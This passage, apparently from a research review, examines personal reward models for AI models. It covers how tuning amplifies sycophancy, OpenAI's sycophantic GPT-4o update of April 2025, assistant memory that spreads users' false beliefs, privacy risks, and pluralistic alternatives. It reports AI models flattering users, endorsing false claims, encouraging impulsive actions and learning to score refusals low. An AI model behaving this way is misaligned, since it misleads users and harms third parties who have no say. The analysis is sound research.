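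Quick feedback also limits the damage from a badly fitted setting. If a model predicts too low a temperature for an office worker, the worker will soon feel cold and turn up the heating, which gives the model reliable new data. But a user who prefers a confident but wrong answer, as in the earlier medicine example, gives feedback that reinforces the error, and may act on the answer before discovering that it is wrong.

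The failure of cohort models is weaker evidence against the shared-basis methods for text. Those methods blend several reward functions for each user instead of assigning the user to one group, and some learned these functions from more than a thousand people, while the cohort models had only a few dozen. But the same comparisons would be useful for text. A developer could check whether a personal reward model beats a simple rule based on the user's past choices, such as always predicting the longer answer for someone who has usually picked longer answers.

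A direct control can make it unnecessary to predict a person's preference. The office workers could heat or cool their own chairs without affecting anyone else, and how they did so predicted their survey answers better than any other input. People can similarly ask a chat assistant for shorter answers or fewer headings. A learned reward is more useful for qualities that people recognise but can't easily describe, such as tact. However, users also have no direct control for correcting the model when it gets these qualities wrong.

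## What goes wrong when a model learns what one person rewards?

A personal reward model learns a person's mistakes along with their tastes, and a policy tuned to score well on it can repeat those mistakes more often than the person made them. The best-studied consequence is sycophancy. This also happens with pooled models, but there other people's judgements can outweigh one user's false belief. There is little direct evidence about personal reward models. *PRISM-X* found more sycophancy in tuned models but did not separate individual from pooled tuning, and most other studies tested pooled reward models or assistants that read a user profile.

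### What a choice leaves out

People judge an answer before they know how its advice will turn out. Someone who shows an assistant a business plan may prefer an answer that praises it to one that criticizes it. If they discover a year later that the criticism was right, the preference pair still records the praise as better.

Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that training on such judgements works when success is immediately visible, as with computer code, but not for advice about relationships or long-term goals. Regret and progress towards a goal would be better evidence, but they appear late, companies rarely measure them, and it is hard to tell which of many answers caused them.

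More feedback from the same person doesn't correct their bias toward responses that agree with them. Random errors average out, but this bias pushes every choice in the same direction, so extra choices only give the model more evidence for rewarding agreement.

### When tuning increases agreement

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when tuning makes a policy more sycophantic. They consider prompts that express a false belief and divide the possible answers into those that endorse the belief and those that correct it. If the starting policy endorses the belief with probability p, tuning changes that probability by

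p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)/Z

Here m₁ is the average of e^(r/β) over the endorsing answers, m₀ is the average over the correcting ones, Z is the average over all answers, and β is the weight of the drift penalty. In the paper, β is the inverse of this weight. Agreement rises exactly when m₁ is larger than m₀.

Tuning can turn a slight bias in a user's choices into a strong habit in the assistant. Suppose a user picks the endorsing answer 60% of the time, which gives the same reward gap of 0.41 as in the blunt-or-cautious example, and the starting policy endorses the belief 20% of the time. After tuning, the policy endorses it 27% of the time with β = 1 and 94% of the time with β = 0.1. Best-of-several selection also amplifies the bias. With four samples, the user sees an endorsing answer 59% of the time.

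With gentle tuning, whether agreement rises or falls depends only on which kind of answer has the higher average reward. With strong tuning, a few very high scores can matter more than the average. For example, suppose every correction scores 0, while nine in ten endorsing answers score −1 and the tenth, which is unusually charming, scores 2. Endorsing answers have the lower average, and gentle tuning (β = 2) reduces agreement from 20% to 17%. Strong tuning (β = 0.5) raises it to 58%, which a developer who checked only the average scores would miss.

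The reward gap comes from choices between an endorsing answer and a correcting one. For each such pair, let P be the probability that raters choose the endorsing answer. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the raters' choices, endorsing answers have the higher average reward exactly when the average of ln(P/(1 − P)) over the pairs is positive. This average can be negative even if a majority of raters choose the endorsing answer in most pairs. For example, it is slightly negative if raters choose the endorsing answer 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten, but only 1% of the time in the tenth.

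Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement by adding a user's mistaken belief to factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that endorsed the belief and 64 that corrected it, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The endorsing answers had the higher average score on about 30–40% of the questions. On those questions, picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample made the selected answers more sycophantic, while on the others it made them less so. These were pooled reward models, so sycophancy can arise without fitting a reward model to one person.

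The paper also derives the smallest penalty that stops tuning from increasing agreement when it is subtracted from the reward of each answer that endorses the user's false belief. In the 60% example, the penalty is 0.41, which equals the reward gap, and it returns agreement to the starting 20%, not to zero. Applying it requires a program that can detect both agreement and false beliefs. The researchers did not test the correction in training. With personal rewards, the developer would also need a different penalty for each user, because the reward gap differs between users.

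### Losing the other raters' votes

Pooling offers some protection against an uncommon false belief. Suppose one rater in ten shares the user's belief and picks the answer endorsing it 60% of the time, while the others pick that answer 20% of the time. The endorsing answer then gets 24% of the pooled choices, so the pooled reward favours the correction by 1.15. With β = 0.1, a policy tuned on the pooled reward almost never endorses the belief, while one tuned on this user's reward does so 94% of the time. But if most raters share a misconception and the user knows better, the personal model is more accurate.

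Shapira and colleagues conjecture that reward models become more sycophantic when the person who wrote a prompt also judges the answers, because writers tend to favour answers that match their beliefs. A personal reward model usually learns from this kind of feedback. Shrinkage reduces the danger only while the user has given little feedback. Nobody appears to have tested the conjecture by training two otherwise identical models, one on judgements from prompt writers and the other on judgements from other people.

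### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April because it had made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), besides flattering users, the model validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

The update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI's earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

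Before release, the small group of users who tried the model liked it, and the automated evaluations looked good. Some expert testers thought its behaviour seemed slightly off, but OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy and released the model because of the positive signals from users. A trial that asks users which answer they like will tend to approve a model that has learned to please them. This also applies to trials of personal reward models.

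OpenAI's account describes a case of pooled feedback going wrong, because the ratings came from users in general rather than from one person with their own reward model. OpenAI says that user memory made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that there was no evidence of a broad increase. The company changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so the effect of the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings alone is unknown.

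### Preference data, judges and user profiles

Measuring sycophancy is difficult because agreeing with a user is often right. In *Sycophancy Claims About Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) reviewed the common methods and found that none measured whether people perceived the answers as sycophantic. They also warn that tests that describe a user in the prompt may mistake ordinary personalisation for sycophancy.

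*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the second problem by counting only inappropriate agreement, where the assistant fails to challenge a claim that calls for correction. A language model judges each answer by comparing it with a label for the claim's validity. Its judgments matched the majority verdict of three researchers on 92% of 299 examples. The study used this measure to examine three possible sources of sycophancy.

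**Preference data.** The researchers graded how agreeable the preferred and rejected answers were in three collections of human choices. The gap is the share of comparisons in which the preferred answer was more agreeable minus the share in which it was less so:

| Dataset | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap | Gap on false moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic's crowdworkers) | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
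| Chatbot Arena (visitors to the site) | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment (annotators in five countries) | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

The preference for agreement was modest and often appeared where agreement was right, as with true factual claims. Visitors to Chatbot Arena judge answers to their own prompts, so the large figure there for false moral claims fits the conjecture about prompt writers. But the datasets also differ in their questions, answers and instructions. The researchers did not train a model on these choices, so these results show what the data rewarded but not how much sycophancy training on it would cause.

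Developers increasingly replace human raters with an automated judge, a language model that scores answers against a written rubric. The researchers selected 20 values, such as supportiveness and empathy, that seemed likely to make a judge favour agreement. Another language model wrote two rubrics for each value, one emphasising it and one favouring its opposite. For example, the rubric emphasising social harmony rewarded avoiding contentious corrections even when the user had the facts wrong.

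The researchers then trained a small, 3-billion-parameter Llama model separately on each rubric. After 1,000 steps, the rate of inappropriate agreement averaged 39.9% with the emphasising rubrics and 36.9% with the opposing ones, a difference of 2.95 percentage points. With a neutral judge, the rate was 37.9%. The difference between the two sets of rubrics grew throughout training, from 0.3 points after ten steps. This difference does not show how much sycophancy typical rubrics cause, because the researchers picked values that were likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the effects went in both directions.

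**Personal context.** The last experiment gave 14 finished assistants messages written to tempt them into agreeing with particular synthetic users. The researchers varied whether the assistant also received a one-paragraph profile of that user, somebody else's profile, or a long earlier conversation:

| Context before the message | Change in inappropriate agreement, in percentage points |
|---|---|
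| Matching profile | +6.97 |
| Matching profile, then a long conversation with that user | +3.53 |
| Matching profile, then a long technical conversation | +2.42 |
| Long personal conversation, no profile | +1.70 to +2.55 |
| Long technical conversation, no profile | −1.45 |
| Somebody else's profile | Little change |

The agreement rate without any context was roughly 22%, so a matching profile raised it by about a third. The rate rose in all 14 models, by between 0.3 percentage points in Claude 4.6 Opus and 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. Another person's profile made little difference, so the extra agreement depended on information that fitted the user. But a stranger's personal conversation also increased agreement somewhat, which suggests that some of the effect comes from a social tone.

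The 6.97 points come on top of whatever these assistants had already learned from their preference data and judges. But the study can't show how much of a model's sycophancy comes from each of the three sources. It measured rubrics in one small model and profiles in 14 others, and the messages were designed to provoke agreement. A profile in the prompt also gives the assistant information about the user, while a personal reward model changes which answers score well, so the effect of a personal reward model could be larger or smaller.

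### When an assistant remembers a mistake

An assistant's memory can carry a user's false belief into later conversations. In *Recalling Too Well*, Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026) simulated users who expressed a misconception, then asked the assistant a related question. On moral questions with a widely accepted answer, GPT-5.2 switched from the right answer to the user's wrong one in 5.7% of cases when it could read the whole earlier conversation. With three commercial memory systems, which store short extracts instead, the rate was 18% to 41%. On science and medical questions, it was below 4% with all three systems.

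The extracts often included the user's claim but omitted the assistant's objection. When the simulated user had accepted the correction, the rate with the worst system fell from 42% to 7%. When the user had been right, the memory systems led the model to answer correctly 72–87% of the moral questions it otherwise got wrong. Memory therefore increases the influence of the user's beliefs, whether true or false. *PersistBench* (2026), another test of stored memories, includes cases where an assistant defers to a user's claimed expertise or flatters their self-image.

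In newer systems, the assistant selects what to save. Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember*, tested 16 models in two such systems. In one example, a user insisted that throwing away belongings was never right, and the assistant saved this as a preferred method and later recommended it in a decluttering guide for someone else.

Later answers relied on the user's claim in 68% of runs where the assistant had saved it and 36% where it had not. Part of this difference may arise because the assistant saved the claims it found most convincing. But in 39% of runs, the saved note stated the claim with more authority than the user had. Newer models relied on the claim much less often. GPT-5.5 did so in 71% and 53% of runs in the two systems, and GPT-6-Sol in 15% and 13%. In the newer generations, though, the rate was still more than twice as high when the claim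 had been saved.

In tests with one model, Mao and colleagues found that editing the saved note worked better than correcting the assistant in conversation, but editing reduced reliance on the claim only from about 37% to 31%. A strong instruction not to save such claims lowered the rate to that of runs without a saved note. A developer can find and delete a sentence in a note, but a personal reward model may spread the same mistake over several weights with no clear meaning.

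### An exact fit can hide the best option

A person's random mistakes can cause a different problem, even if the assistant knows exactly what the person wants. Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*, study an assistant that ranks m options and shows the top k to a person, who picks from those. The person has a true ranking but sometimes perceives it wrongly.

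In their example, Alice wants the best of three routes, and the other two are worth nothing to her. Her true order is 1, 2, 3, but she confuses routes 1 and 2 one time in ten. She never prefers route 3 to route 1.

| Routes shown to Alice | How often she picks the best route |
|---|---|
| All three | 90% |
| 1 and 2, the top of her true ranking | 90% |
| 1 and 3 | 100% |

An assistant that copies her ranking shows her the two routes she confuses, while one that puts the last two routes in the wrong order leaves out the one she might pick by mistake. Song and colleagues prove that when only the favourite has any value, the best assistant ranks it first and all the other options in reverse order. Ranking the favourite lower always makes the person worse off.

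How much this matters depends on how much worse the second-best option is. If route 2 is one minute slower than route 1, the exact fit adds six seconds to Alice's journey on average. If route 2 is 20 minutes slower, it adds two minutes. When options below the favourite also have value, a less exact fit can still help if the favourite is worth far more than the options that change places and the person is reasonably accurate. It makes things worse if the person is very error-prone or if the options that change places are both near the top.

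The assistant also has to identify Alice's favourite correctly. Suppose it sometimes mistakes route 2 for route 1, and Alice recognises the better of the two 90% of the time. Showing her the assistant's first and last choices is then better than showing its top two only if the assistant picks the wrong favourite less than 10% of the time. Personal reward models correctly predict only about two-thirds of real people's recorded choices. Even allowing for noise in those choices, the models are probably not reliable enough to justify deliberately leaving out the second-best answer.

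The result doesn't apply to an assistant that gives a single answer, because the user has nothing to choose from. The paper also doesn't train a reward model. Still, the result suggests that a developer who shows several answers should make them easy to tell apart. Distinct answers can also help when many people share one assistant. If 99% of users want one thing and 1% want another, a shortlist that maximises average benefit may leave the 1% worse off than if they had no assistant. Occasionally including an unusual option can help them without much harm to the majority, who will mostly ignore it.

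### Refusals, other people and private traits

If a user keeps choosing full answers over refusals, a personal reward model can learn to score refusals low. Dong and colleagues measured a drop in safety scores in reward models fitted to simulated users, which is the nearest evidence, though it does not concern refusals directly. A pooled model can also learn to score refusals low, but one user would have little influence on it.

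The usual reply is to keep safety rules the same for everyone, but those rules can lose influence if they are only one reward signal among several. This happened to OpenAI's main reward signal in the GPT-4o update, when the company added other signals alongside it. A separate check that rejects dangerous answers before the personal reward ranks the rest can't lose influence in this way.

Advice that pleases the user can also harm other people. If someone asks whether they were right to stop speaking to their sister, the sister doesn't get to rate the answer. Anderson and colleagues cite experiments in which sycophantic models made users less willing to act considerately towards others and more dependent on the assistant. They argue that training for each user's satisfaction leaves out these effects. Raters in pooled training also judge answers without hearing from the people affected. But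 some of those raters will have been in the sister's position, and a reward model fitted to the user alone excludes their judgments.

They propose adding limits on harm to others and measuring outcomes after the conversation has ended. They would make this an optional mode in which the assistant explains its disagreement and the user can overrule it. That protects the user's autonomy, but people who most want to hear that they are right may never turn it on.

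The privacy risk is more specific to personal models, because a pooled model stores nothing about an individual user. Suppose 20% of users are devout, and devout users choose a religious message of condolence 80% of the time, while others choose it 20% of the time. A user who chooses the religious message three times in a row then has a 94% chance of being devout, although nobody asked about their religion. The personal weights can contain this information even if the developer never labels it.

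An assistant can also reveal or misuse what it has stored. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models*, gave 13 models user profiles and memories that included details such as physical and mental health. They asked questions whose answers didn't depend on who was asking. Scores for keeping irrelevant personal details out of the answers worsened by an average of 46%. In a separate test with requests for advice, scores for the range of useful suggestions worsened by 42%. The models received the traits directly, so the study does not show how accurately a system could infer them from choices.

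A developer could leave sensitive qualities out of the shared basis and let personal weights affect only things like length and layout. This would hurt users like the grieving person who wanted religious comfort, because the model could no longer learn that preference. If the developer asked for permission first, that person could state the preference openly and everyone else could keep theirs private.

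## Is it justified to give each user a separate reward model?

Giving each user a separate reward model, or a few personal weights on a shared one, is easiest to justify for matters of style, which affect hardly anyone but the user. The wider moral argument is that pooling is unfair to people with unusual tastes. Even if it is, personal reward models are only one of several remedies, and researchers haven't shown that they help those people most.

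### Does the average user exist?

Gârbacea argues for personal models in a position paper at ICML 2026. She says pooled training serves a hypothetical average user who may match no real person. She describes people's tastes as separate clusters, with the pooled model in the empty space between them, and compares pooling to making one shoe size for everybody.

Whether the pooled model settles on a compromise that no user wants depends on how satisfaction falls as the fit gets worse. Suppose half of users want answers of 100 words and half want 500. If dissatisfaction grows with the square of the error, the best single length is 300 words, which neither group wants. If it grows in proportion to the error, every length from 100 to 500 is equally good on average. If an answer more than 100 words off is useless to a user, the best length satisfies one group completely and fails the other.

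With only two options, there may be no compromise between them. In Gârbacea's 60/40 example, a strongly tuned policy gives the majority, who prefer bluntness, exactly what they want. That doesn't fit her claim that pooled training fully satisfies no one.

Her claim becomes more plausible as the number of qualities grows. If half of users are close to the average on each of eight unrelated qualities, only one in 256 is close on all eight. But the other 255 may not mind most of the mismatches. *PRISM-X* participants liked the pooled model better than the untuned one, so a model fitted to average preferences can be an improvement for users even if it is nobody's ideal.

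### People who lose repeatedly

Gârbacea also argues that disadvantages add up. Someone with minority tastes in formality, detail and communication style gets a model that is wrong on all three.

How many people this affects depends on whether the same people are in the minority each time. Suppose users split 60 to 40 on each of three qualities. If the splits are unrelated, 6% of users are in the minority on all three and 22% on none, so most users get some of the qualities they want but not all. If the same 40% are in the minority every time, they get none of the qualities they want, while the other 60% get all three. The average user gets 1.8 of the three in both cases, so a developer who looks only at average satisfaction can't tell them apart.

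The complaint of unfairness is much stronger when the same people are always in the minority, but there is little evidence that this is common. The five busiest Reddit raters usually sided with the majority, although such a small group is unlikely to include people with the rarest tastes.

### Who does the rating

The best-supported premise is that raters don't represent users. Gârbacea cites research in which language models' opinions were closer to those of liberal, educated, Western groups than to those of other groups. She adds that models tend to describe a Western wedding when asked what a wedding looks like.

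However, this is also an argument for recruiting different raters. A developer could train the model to describe several kinds of wedding or ask which country the user has in mind, which would help people who have never given feedback. A personal reward model would help only users who had made enough choices. As with the religious condolences, it would also help only if the policy sometimes described other weddings.

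### Would anyone be worse off?

Gârbacea argues that personalisation is a Pareto improvement because it serves users with minority tastes better and leaves everyone else no worse off.

This is true if the system knows each user's taste, but it has to estimate that taste from a few noisy choices. Suppose each user in the 60/40 example makes three choices, picks their real favourite 80% of the time, and then gets the style they chose more often. The system will identify the right style for 90% of users, compared with the pooled model's 60%. About 90% of the cautious users gain, but about 10% of the blunt users now get cautious answers, although the pooled model had served them correctly. Separate models are therefore not a Pareto improvement unless those blunt users can easily switch back.

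She also cites gains of 15–30% over non-personalised baselines on LaMP, a benchmark of personalised text tasks. But on Pref-LaMP, a related test using paper titles, personal reward models did no better than a pooled one.

### Objections to separate models

One objection is that pooled models are good enough for most people. Gârbacea replies that satisfied users have never tried anything better, and that an average can look fine even when some people are badly served. *PRISM-X* let people compare the two, and individual tuning beat pooled tuning by an average of only 1.46 points out of 100. But her point about averages still holds, because the average would be the same if one person in 20 gained about 29 points and nobody else gained anything.

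A second objection is that separate reward models make an assistant harder to hold accountable. If it behaves differently for each user, regulators can't test it once and know how it treats everyone. Users who compare answers can't easily tell whether a difference reflects their tastes or discrimination. Gârbacea would keep the accuracy and safety limits described earlier, an approach she calls "bounded personalization". Kirk and colleagues have proposed similar limits, arranged in tiers.

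With a shared basis, an auditor can check some of these limits without testing every user. Let Δₖ be the safe answer's score on basis function k minus the dangerous answer's score. If the developer keeps each personal weight between lₖ and hₖ, the smallest lead the safe answer can have for any user is

Σₖ min(lₖΔₖ, hₖΔₖ)

For example, suppose the safe answer scores one point higher on caution and one point lower on brevity, and the brevity weight can be anything from −1 to 1. A minimum weight of 1.5 on caution guarantees the safe answer a lead of at least 0.5. The check covers only the pairs the auditor examines, and it wouldn't work if each user had a separately trained network.

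Giving each user a separate reward model takes less computing than it might seem. Eight weights for each of a billion users would take up about 32 gigabytes, which fits on a memory card. For methods that need more parameters per user, Gârbacea points to S-LoRA, a system that runs thousands of small add-ons to a language model on one graphics processor. The greater demand is on users' time, since each user has to make comparisons before the model has any data about them.

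### Why not just ask for it?

The simplest alternative is for users to say what they want in the prompt. Gârbacea objects that they would have to keep repeating themselves, that long histories don't fit in a prompt, and that prompts change the surface of an answer more easily than the reasoning behind it. The first two objections hardly apply to a short instruction such as "be blunt", which an assistant can save. It is still slightly unfair that people with majority tastes get the right style without asking, and asking doesn't help people who can't describe what they want.

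In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Poole and Jahanbakhsh (2026) tested how much tuning adds to a prompt. They used a psychological questionnaire that measures how much people prioritise 19 values, such as achievement, tradition and care for others, and chose 152 very different profiles from 959 Americans' answers. Llama 3.1 8B then advised a simulated user with each profile on invented dilemmas in which two values conflict.

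The method doesn't train a reward model for each user. For each dilemma, the system multiplies the user's questionnaire score on each value by that value's relevance, then selects the two values with the highest results. It names these values in the prompt, along with relevant values that matter less to the user. The strongest version also switches on a small add-on for each selected value, which the researchers trained by direct preference optimisation. The add-ons work rather like a shared basis, and the questionnaire supplies the personal weights.

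GPT-4o-mini then rated how strongly each answer expressed the relevant values, and the researchers compared its ratings with the user's own priorities:

| What the system used | Rank correlation with the user's priorities | Logical quality out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 | 4.0 |
| Whole value profile in the prompt | 0.29 | 3.6 |
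| Relevant values in the prompt | 0.37 | 3.8 |
| Relevant values in the prompt, plus add-ons | 0.52 | 3.4 |

The prompt alone achieved about three-fifths of the total improvement, so tuning also helped. Demographic facts added almost nothing, which is a reason not to treat people as typical members of their group. Human readers also rated the tuned answers as less well reasoned, but their ratings fell less, from 4.1 to 3.9.

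These correlations measure whether an answer reflects someone's stated values, not whether that person would prefer it or benefit from it. The effect of prompting was also hard for human readers to see. They rated the selected values at 4.6 out of 6 in prompted answers and 4.4 in ordinary ones.

Poole and Jahanbakhsh grouped users by their top value. The group that ended up least well matched put self-enhancement first, meaning power, status, achievement or wealth. The researchers suggest that the model's cautious, considerate defaults work against these values. This group still gained more than the group that ended highest, rising from −0.04 to 0.41 while the other rose from 0.24 to 0.61, so the method narrowed the gap between them but did not close it.

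Whether the remaining gap is unfair depends on the advice. Someone who cares about their career has a reasonable complaint if the assistant keeps telling them to spend more time with friends. The complaint is weaker if they want help dominating their colleagues. Poole and Jahanbakhsh also warn that advice matched to a person's values is probably more persuasive, so a company could use the same profile to sell them something.

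### Other ways to handle disagreement

A personal reward model responds to disagreement by giving each user what that user seems to want. Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), in *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment*, describe three other aims for a model whose users disagree:

- **Overton pluralism.** The model presents all the reasonable answers. An answer counts as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a substantial part of the population agrees with it.
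- **Steerable pluralism.** The model faithfully adopts a perspective that someone specifies, such as a value or a school of thought.
- **Distributional pluralism.** The model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) illustrates these aims with the question of whether a city should expand its car-free streets. In its invented population, 50% want a broad expansion, 30% want an expansion with exemptions, and 20% want no change. The table adds a question of style, in which 60% of users want a short explanation of compound interest and 40% want a detailed one.

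| | Should the city expand car-free streets? | How long should the explanation be? |
|---|---|---|
| Overton pluralism | Explains all three positions | Gives a short and a detailed version, which together are longer than anyone wanted |
| Steerable pluralism | Argues from a stated priority, such as access for people with limited mobility | Short if the user asks for a short one |
| Distributional pluralism | Supports a broad expansion in half of conversations, exemptions in 30% and no change in 20% | Short in 60% of conversations, whoever is asking |
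| Personal reward model | Favours the position that the user's past choices suggest they will like | Short for users who have usually picked short answers |

For the style question, the personal reward model works well because nobody needs to see the other version. Steering works equally well if the user knows what to ask for. Distributional pluralism is a poor choice because it ignores who is asking, but Sorensen and colleagues intend it mainly for uses such as simulating a population's survey answers.

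For the question about streets, presenting the range of views has a clear advantage because a resident deciding how to vote learns why others disagree. A personal reward model could instead give supporters and opponents different arguments without either group knowing. Gârbacea accepts that this could erode the common knowledge that public debate depends on. She also points out that pooled models can make opinions more alike, citing a study in which heavy users of language models wrote nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions.

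Overton pluralism also has problems. Somebody has to decide which views are reasonable, and a model that presents a fringe view beside a well-supported one creates false balance. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating how much support each view has, though they note that language models were poor at expressing certainty accurately. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*, a 2026 review, reports the view that ordinary training is compatible with Overton pluralism because longer answers often include a few perspectives. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains a single small model to cover several views.

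Steerable pluralism is the closest of the three to a personal reward model. The main difference is that the user or developer names the perspective instead of the system inferring it from past choices. Naming it makes a mistake easier to notice, but a label such as a religion or political party can lead the model to answer with a stereotype.

Wu and Bodhwani treat personalisation as related to pluralistic alignment but not a form of it, because success at one doesn't imply success at the other. For example, a model could perfectly predict every resident's view of car-free streets without ever showing any of them a different view. A model that matches a whole population can also be wrong about the groups within it. In one of their examples, two groups of equal size choose an option 80% and 20% of the time, and a model that swaps the two groups' rates still gets the overall 50% exactly right.

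A developer can use different approaches for different questions. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose that a system first detect whether people disagree, then present several positions, personalise its answer, or refer the question for a participatory decision. The system would apply hard limits on safety and privacy before any of these, and ask a question if the request was unclear. Current models seem poor at the detection step. In a pilot with 91 invented prompts, only 14% of answers from four models handled the conflict, disagreement or ambiguity properly.

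### Could competition do the job?

The arguments so far assume a developer who wants to serve users well. Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition*, ask what happens if providers have other aims, such as a drug maker that offers a medical assistant and profits from prescriptions. In their model, each provider first commits to how its assistant will behave. Each user then chooses a provider, talks to the assistant and decides what to do. The model has a personalised version, in which a provider can treat every user differently, and an anonymous version, in which it has to offer everyone the same assistant.

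The main theorem requires Weak Market Alignment, which has two conditions. First, a provider's gain must be roughly a sum of separate gains from each user's action. Second, each user's benefit must be roughly a weighted sum of the providers' gains from that user, with no negative weights. In the personalised version, every user then does about as well in any stable outcome as with a perfectly aligned assistant that knew only what all the relevant providers know.

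To see why, suppose one user does worse than that. Any provider could attract her by offering her the ideal assistant, without changing anything for its other customers. If the outcome is stable, no provider gains by doing so. But her benefit is a weighted sum of the providers' gains, so she wouldn't gain either, which contradicts the assumption that she did worse.

The anonymous version can fail badly. In a numerical case of the counterexample, two users each want to find the right one of 20 options. The right option is worth 1 to them, a wrong one is worth 0, and choosing none is worth 0.1. Two providers know which option is right. Provider A gains 1/3 if user 1 chooses the right option and 2/3 if user 2 chooses none, while provider B's interests are the reverse.

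Provider A gains 1/3 if it tells everyone the answer, but 2/3 if both providers stay silent. Provider B faces the same choice, so both can stay silent and leave each user with 0.1. If the providers can treat users separately, A informs user 1 and B informs user 2. Each user then gets 1, and each provider gets 1/3.

The two users in this example want the same thing. Personalisation helps them because it lets providers make separate offers, not because anyone has learned their tastes. The theorem therefore supports letting providers treat users differently, but it provides little evidence on whether a reward model fitted to past choices would do this well.

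It also requires users to know how useful each assistant is to them and always choose the best one. People who prefer a flattering assistant don't do this. The condition on providers' interests can fail too. If every provider sells drugs and a patient would do better with exercise, no weighted sum of the providers' gains matches her interests.

Collina and colleagues prove that anonymous assistants can also serve everyone well under a stricter condition, where each provider's gain is a weighted sum of the users' benefits. In one version of the proof, the assistant first asks what kind of user it is talking to, and users have no reason to lie. So a direct question can sometimes replace a stored profile. But existing users can lose their guarantee if a new user with different interests joins the anonymous market, while in the personalised market they keep it.

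The researchers also checked the conditions on American opinion surveys, treating demographic groups as users and language models as providers. Adding models to a weighted combination improved its match to each group's answers. The fit varied by group, and among political groups it was always worst for the most conservative. These models weren't competing for the groups, so the test shows only that the conditions might hold approximately.

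### Three claims that need different support

People who argue for personal reward models often conflate the ideas that pooling is unfair, that personal models would treat people better, and that users have a claim to them.

Pooling is unfair only if the same people repeatedly lose out on something that matters and the developer could have prevented it with reasonable effort. The assistant that leaves out grants for poorer students is a strong example, because those students lose money and may never find out. A user who wanted 200 words and got 300 has little to complain about, and a user who wanted false reassurance and didn't get it has no valid complaint.

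Experiments are needed to find out whether personal models serve these users better, because the small average gains in existing trials don't settle it. Researchers could look for people whose choices the pooled model predicts badly, then use a second set of choices to exclude those it predicted badly only by chance. The remaining people would compare answers from a personal model, a better pooled model and an ordinary model with their wishes in the prompt. Researchers would also have to check that the answers were accurate and useful.

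Users have a claim to a personal reward model only if a developer wrongs them by not providing one. Showing that they would benefit from one isn't enough, since people would benefit from many things that companies don't owe them. If people depend on the assistant and can't easily choose another, for instance because their school or a public office uses it, equality might entitle them to service as good as other people's. But the developer could provide that by recruiting better raters or adding a setting.

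Gârbacea also appeals to autonomy, arguing that people should define their own preferences instead of having dominant norms imposed on them. This argument supports controls that users can see and change more than weights that a system infers. But she warns that satisfying people's current preferences too well may remove the friction that leads them to reconsider those preferences.

She would also let users opt out of personalisation and delete their data. Users who do so, and all new users, still depend on the pooled model, so a developer whose pooled model treats a minority unfairly can't fix this with personal reward models alone.

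## Which quantities can be left to individual calibration?

Individual calibration means adjusting a setting to one person's reactions and judging the result only by those reactions. This is enough for an answer's layout and ordinary tone, and for its length if nothing essential is left out. Facts, medical advice and refusals need a further test, because a user can like an answer that is wrong or harms somebody else.

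### Five conditions

The five conditions below are an analysis based on the comfort studies and the research on sycophancy, not a published standard.

1. The quantity lies on a few scales with known limits. If a developer keeps replies between 50 and 500 words, even the worst fit is at most 450 words off. Nobody can state such a limit for tact.
2. The user notices an error soon. Someone who asks ten questions a day and spots a bad setting at once has received one bad answer. If they need a month to spot it, they have received about 300.
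3. The user can undo the error. Changing a setting doesn't reverse what the user did on the strength of an earlier answer. In ChatGPT, as OpenAI's *Custom instructions for ChatGPT* explains, edited instructions affect only future conversations.
4. The cost of an error falls on the user alone. A curt tone in a chat affects the person who chose it. The same tone in an email drafted for a colleague affects the colleague, who had no say.
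5. The user's liking an answer is most of what makes it right. One test is whether the user could learn a fact that would make them withdraw their approval. Someone who liked a confident answer about a medicine would do so on learning that the dose was wrong. It is hard to think of a fact that would do the same to a preference for bullet points.

When a quantity has many scales, or when errors in it are slow to show or hard to undo, a developer can compensate by asking more questions and changing the setting in small steps. This doesn't work when other people bear the consequences or when what the user likes is a poor guide to what is right, because more feedback then only reinforces the error.

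Gârbacea bases her own limits on individual calibration on whether a behaviour has external effects. She includes factual accuracy among the behaviours that do, but a wrong answer about a dose mainly harms the person who asked. The condition about liking better explains why accuracy shouldn't depend on a user's taste.

### Seven quantities compared

| Quantity | Few scales, known limits? | Errors noticed soon? | Errors easy to undo? | Cost on the user alone? | Liking makes it right? | Leave it to the user? |
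|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply length | Yes | If too long; not always if too short | Usually | Usually | Mostly | Yes, above a minimum |
| Tone | Partly | Yes | Yes | In a chat, but not in messages to others | Mostly | Yes, with care when the user is distressed |
| Amount of explanation | Partly | If confusing; not if a warning is missing | Usually | Usually | Partly | Yes, if essential information stays |
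| A robot's distance | Yes | Yes | Yes, short of a collision | Unless others are nearby | Mostly | Yes, outside a safety distance |
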